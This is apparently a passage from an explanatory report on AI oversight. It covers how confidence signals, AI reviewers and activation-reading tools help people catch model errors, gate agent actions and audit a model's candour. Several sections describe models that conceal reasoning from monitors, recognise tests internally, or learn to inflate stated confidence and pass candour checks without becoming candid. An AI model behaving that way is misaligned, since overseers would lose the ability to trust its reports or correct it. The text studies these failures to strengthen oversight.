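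The 2025 ranking puts declining above any wrong answer, unlike the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. But a ranking does not specify how much worse one outcome is than the next, so it does not determine whether a model that is 60% sure should answer plainly, hedge or decline. To train that behaviour, a developer has to choose the sizes of the rewards, which determine the confidence thresholds.

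Asking a model to be both calibrated and open about its own confidence gives it two goals that can conflict when it is consistently wrong, as in the 1985 example.

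## Which signal to use for which oversight decision

No single signal can both expose a model's consistent errors and show whether the model is candid about its confidence, so the right signal depends on what the overseer has to decide. To choose which answers to check, whether an agent may act, or how far to trust an AI reviewer, she needs a signal that separates correct outputs from incorrect ones on that task. The signal has to be a faithful report of the model's internal uncertainty only when she is judging the model's candour.

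The signals also differ in access and cost.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Stated confidence weighted by token probabilities | Probabilities of the digits in the rating | A few tokens |
| Token-probability confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none |
| Answer consistency | Text only | Usually 5 to 20 more answers, and a comparison of their meanings |
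| Probe | Activations, and marked answers for training | Very little after training |
| Tool that translates activations into text | Activations, and a second trained model | One or more replies from the second model |

### Which answers a person should check

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and people have time to check about 200. If a signal flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, people check 60 + 135 = 195 answers and catch 60 errors. The other 805 answers contain 40 errors, a rate of about 5%. If the model instead stated 90% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the checkers would have to pick 195 answers at random and would catch only about 20 errors.

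With a single cut-off, the first signal has an AUROC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.15)/2, or about 0.73. A fairly ordinary signal can therefore triple the number of errors caught, though it still misses 40 others. When people check the least confident answers first, only the order of the scores matters, so overconfidence does no harm if the wrong answers still score lower than the right ones.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The combined score multiplied the uncertainty from token probabilities by the average disagreement with ten other sampled answers. The table gives the AUROC of each signal, but the paper does not report consistency on its own for two of the tasks.

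| Questions | Stated confidence | Token probability | Answer consistency | Combination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 0.65 | 0.67 | – | 0.69 |
| About a passage | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Trivia | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| School mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 | – | 0.79 |

Stated confidence did worst on every task. On the mathematics problems it averaged 99%, although only 65% of the answers were right. Asking five times and giving more weight to answers that agreed raised its AUROC on these problems to 0.74, which could help an overseer who can see only text. The combination was hardly better than token probability, despite needing ten more answers. However, the signals were not all tested on the same answers. On trivia, 50% of the answers with stated confidence were right, compared with 61% of those with token probabilities, so some of the gap between the signals may come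 from differences in the answers.

The signals differ less in larger models. For Gemma 3 27B's trivia answers, Kumaran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for token probability, and stated confidence was better calibrated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few questions the differences could easily be due to chance. An overseer can't assume that the best signal for one model or task will be the best for another.

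Ties are a practical problem with stated confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3 32B gave only eight different confidence scores when classifying film reviews, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 answers in the example scored 95% and only 100 scored lower. After checking those 100, people would have to choose the next 100 at random from the 550.

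Ties can also distort comparisons between signals. Researchers often plot how accuracy rises as they reject the least confident answers, then measure the area under the curve. A signal with eight values gives only a few points on this curve, and researchers have to decide how to join them. Consistency ranked best with one method of joining the points and worst with another. The researchers who found this recommend joining them with steps rather than sloping lines. With steps, weighting the digits of the stated number by their token probabilities did best. It scored 2.3 points higher than the plain number and needed no further calls to the model.

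This weighting also works with confidence training. When Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models on examples with a wide range of confidence levels, the AUROC of the weighted score rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on tasks like those in training. An overseer who can see token probabilities therefore has little reason to use the unweighted number for ranking.

The probability of the answer is a riskier choice for models that reason first, because their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write it. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* with eight models, including two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice questions eight times. In one model, the AUROC of a score based on the spread of token probabilities ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the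 questions. A score based on the spread of the eight final answers was much steadier, averaging 0.83 to 0.88 across the models.

Althoubi also fitted a weighted combination of six signals. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the weight on the answer's token probability was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. The negative weight shows only what token probability added once the other five signals were known, so it doesn't establish Althoubi's conclusion that high token probability predicted errors when the model reasoned. On its own, high token probability might still have predicted right answers.

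The combination did no better than consistency alone on the four sets of questions that Althoubi had not used to fit it. For a reasoning model, repeated answers are probably the best starting point if the overseer can sample the model many times. Ding cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 by stopping once the answers agreed, without making the majority answer less accurate.

Lucky guesses limit how well any signal can separate right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice questions. In Althoubi's example, a model answered 38.6% of four-option questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly among the options for the rest, it knew the answers to about 18% of the questions, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.74. The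 model's consistency had an AUROC of 0.61, which looks better compared with 0.74 than with 1.

When nobody is available to check doubtful answers, the system can withhold them, but withholding a right answer deprives the user of it, whereas checking it takes a few minutes. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues described earlier, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.71, the loss would still be about 28%. It falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95, higher than any Yona and colleagues found reported for questions that depend on factual knowledge. They suggest giving doubtful answers with a hedge instead.

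### Whether an agent may proceed

An *agent* is a model that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Its overseer has to decide when it may act alone and when it must ask a person. Suppose a wrong action takes 50 minutes to repair and asking takes 5. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting alone costs 50(1 − p) minutes on average. If the person always gives the right answer, the agent should act alone only when

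p > 1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of an error)

which is 90% here. Models hardly adjust to penalties stated in a prompt, so a separate program should apply the threshold.

A program that takes the stated confidence at face value could do a lot of damage. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, scored twelve models by how well their stated confidence would guide a choice between answering and declining. They used the same penalty rule as RiskEval but averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a stated confidence of s, this gives

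score = s if the answer is right

score = s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A wrong answer stated at 90% confidence scores −1.40, and one stated at 99% scores −3.62, which cancels out more than three right answers at 99%. Declining every question scores 0. On short factual questions, all twelve models had calibration errors of 49% to 84% and scored below 0, so following their stated confidence would have been worse than never answering.

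Some miscalibration is easy to correct. Wu and colleagues used marked answers to replace each stated confidence level with a better estimate of the success rate, which made the confidence more useful. Because this recalibration preserves the order of the scores, it does not make them better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Long tasks need much higher confidence at each step. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, it has only a 67% chance of getting them all right. To raise that to 90%, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of being right.

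An agent's confidence should not decide whether it acts alone when an error could do severe harm. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as stopping to ask a person, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is above 99.9%. Even 3,000 recorded actions without an error would only just support a success rate that high, at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence. A person should therefore approve every action of this kind, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

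For lower-stakes, reversible actions, a developer could have the agent propose its next action several times and ask a person if the proposals differ. This requires only the agent's text output, and no proposal takes effect until the program chooses one, but it multiplies the computation for each step. Weighted stated confidence takes less computation. The comparisons described above used questions with known answers, so neither method has much direct support for agents. Yona and colleagues also want agents to use their uncertainty to decide when to search for information and how far to trust what they find.

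Confidence thresholds can fail when the prompt changes, and an agent's prompt changes at every step as results come in. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested five kinds of confidence score on nine models. Scores with good calibration or discrimination often shifted when the researchers reworded the prompt, or failed to change when they substituted a different answer. An agent can also be right that a command will work without having permission to run it, so its confidence can't replace a rule about what it may do.

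### How much weight to give an AI reviewer's verdict

The best guide to how far to trust an AI reviewer's verdict is the reviewer's record on similar answers that people have already marked. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, the same rates as the signal in the checking example. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer rejects 195 answers, of which 60 are wrong, so a rejection raises the chance of an error from 10% to 31%. It approves the other 805, of which 40 are wrong, so an approval lowers the chance to 5%. A rejection is a good reason to check an answer, even though most rejected answers are right.

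If the reviewer can return token probabilities, the probability it gives to "correct" rather than "incorrect" also serves as a graded score. The overseer can move the cutoff on this score to send more or fewer answers to people. Each answer requires one extra reply from the reviewer, and people have to mark enough answers to establish how often the reviewer is right.

A second reviewer is valuable only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its error rates match the first's but its errors are independent, it will approve 16 of the 40 wrong answers that the first let through, and about 650 of the 765 right ones. The error rate then falls from 5% among answers the first approves to 2.4% among answers both approve. If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, the rate stays at 5%.

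Models from different companies share some mistakes. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, then put some of the same science questions to three of Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10 of 14), but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 (6 of 12) could be due to chance. The samples are small, some of the answer keys may be wrong, and the models were answering questions rather than reviewing answers. The results are still a reason to test a pair of reviewer models together before relying on their agreement.

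Agreement is even weaker evidence when it comes from a single model. The model that always answered "1985", with a token probability and stated confidence of 97%, might also approve that answer when asked to review it. The repeated answer, the token probability, the stated confidence and the approval could all result from one false fact that the model learned in training.

Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. In 77% of the results Ding collected from GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the model's 50 answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and got only about half of these questions right, so a stronger model should have a lower error rate. Althoubi also cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that used semantic entropy to detect errors. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between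 samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated every time.

Reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when it is asked a question again. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If five of eight answers are wrong, and four of those are 1985 and one is 1981, this chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised the chance in all ten comparisons. On 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger one. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions that the models got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. With reasoning on, an overseer therefore has fewer errors to find, but repeating the question is less likely to reveal them.

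A reviewer is more useful if it has evidence that the first model lacked. It could run the code, repeat a calculation with a different program or look up a date in a reliable source. These checks can contradict a false memory, whereas another sample from the same model will probably repeat it.

A confidence score can help decide which questions need a person without helping to choose between two answers to the same question. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that reflected only question difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave every answer to the same question the same confidence. The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice stayed the same in substance for only 35% of them. An overseer who uses a model to compare two answers should therefore repeat the comparison with the answers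 swapped, and give little weight to a preference that changes.

### Whether a model is being candid about its uncertainty

A high AUROC does not show that a model reports its internal uncertainty faithfully, so an overseer has to compare the stated confidence with a specific internal quantity in the same context. If she can see only text, she can use consistency as a rough upper limit. Researchers with access to activations can run steering experiments like those described earlier, but these take too much work to do for every answer, so they suit an audit of the model better than routine monitoring. They also work only if the researchers have chosen the right quantity, since ratings may express how ready the model is to stand by an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

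An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested whether an oracle's confidence indicates when its answers are right. They used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and asked four oracles to name the word from the activations. There were 20 possible words and 6,000 trials for each oracle and method. The ranges in the table cover all four oracles.

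| Source of the oracle's confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probabilities of the 20 listed words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 answers at temperature 1 | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Stated number | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

The stated number was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. But as with the bunched ratings, the underlying probabilities were still informative, even though the most likely of the five confidence labels was nearly always "very high".

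Scoring the 20 listed words also made the oracles more accurate. They found the right word in 53% to 65% of trials, compared with 22% to 43% when they wrote freely. But an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list to score. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among repeated answers, which requires 20 replies. Their experiment tested the oracle's confidence in its own reading, not whether it can detect how uncertain the other model is, so an oracle's description of a model as "60% sure" would need separate testing.

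Another tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, has a built-in check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but this training does not directly reward accurate descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model sometimes internally represented its situation as a test when its output did not mention one. The researchers used other methods to check such findings.

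Anthropic now bases some monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, but the interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey writes that the company wants them because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. In checks of a model's candour, these tools are best used to find cases that deserve a closer test.

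Once a model's stated confidence affects its reward, training can change the stated number without changing the internal uncertainty it is supposed to report. For example, if a developer sends low-confidence answers to people and counts each referral as a failure, training will favour high stated confidence, even on answers that need checking. Scoring-rule training rewards accurate numbers instead, but a model can earn that reward by recognising hard questions rather than by reporting its internal uncertainty.

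If developers use a candour test as a training reward, the model might learn to pass it without becoming more candid. Overseers therefore need checks that are not used in training, such as new questions marked by people and experiments that alter the model's internal state. The people who run these checks should also keep the questions and results from anyone choosing which version of the model to release, or that choice will favour versions that happen to pass.

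### Validating a signal before relying on it

An overseer can test a signal with a fairly short procedure:

1. **Mark real answers.** Collect about 1,000 answers from the actual task, using the same model, prompt and settings, and have people mark them without seeing the confidence scores. If 100 are wrong, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With only 20 wrong answers, the margin is about 21 points.
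2. **Compare the signals on the same answers.** Count missing scores too. Ding's program could read a stated confidence for only 39 of 50 science questions and 3 of 50 mathematics questions, so a comparison that ignored the gaps would have been misleading.
3. **Set the threshold on half of the answers and test it on the other half.** Then try it on a later batch or a new subject. When Althoubi fitted a combined score to Gemma models and applied it to Olmo models, its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted to Olmo.
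4. **Count the errors caught with the checks available.** Compare the total with random selection and with a simple cue such as answer length. Althoubi found that counting words like "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.81 on one set of mathematics problems, but this fell to 0.47 after removing the effect of length.
5. **Change the wording and the answer.** The score should stay about the same when the prompt or answer has the same meaning in different words. If the signal has to choose between answers, it should also change when a wrong answer replaces a right one.
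6. **Keep checking some answers that the signal does not flag.** In the example, 5% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so 40 random checks a week would find about 20 errors in ten weeks. Finding 40 would suggest that the signal had stopped working or the task had become harder. Repeat the whole procedure whenever the model or prompt changes.
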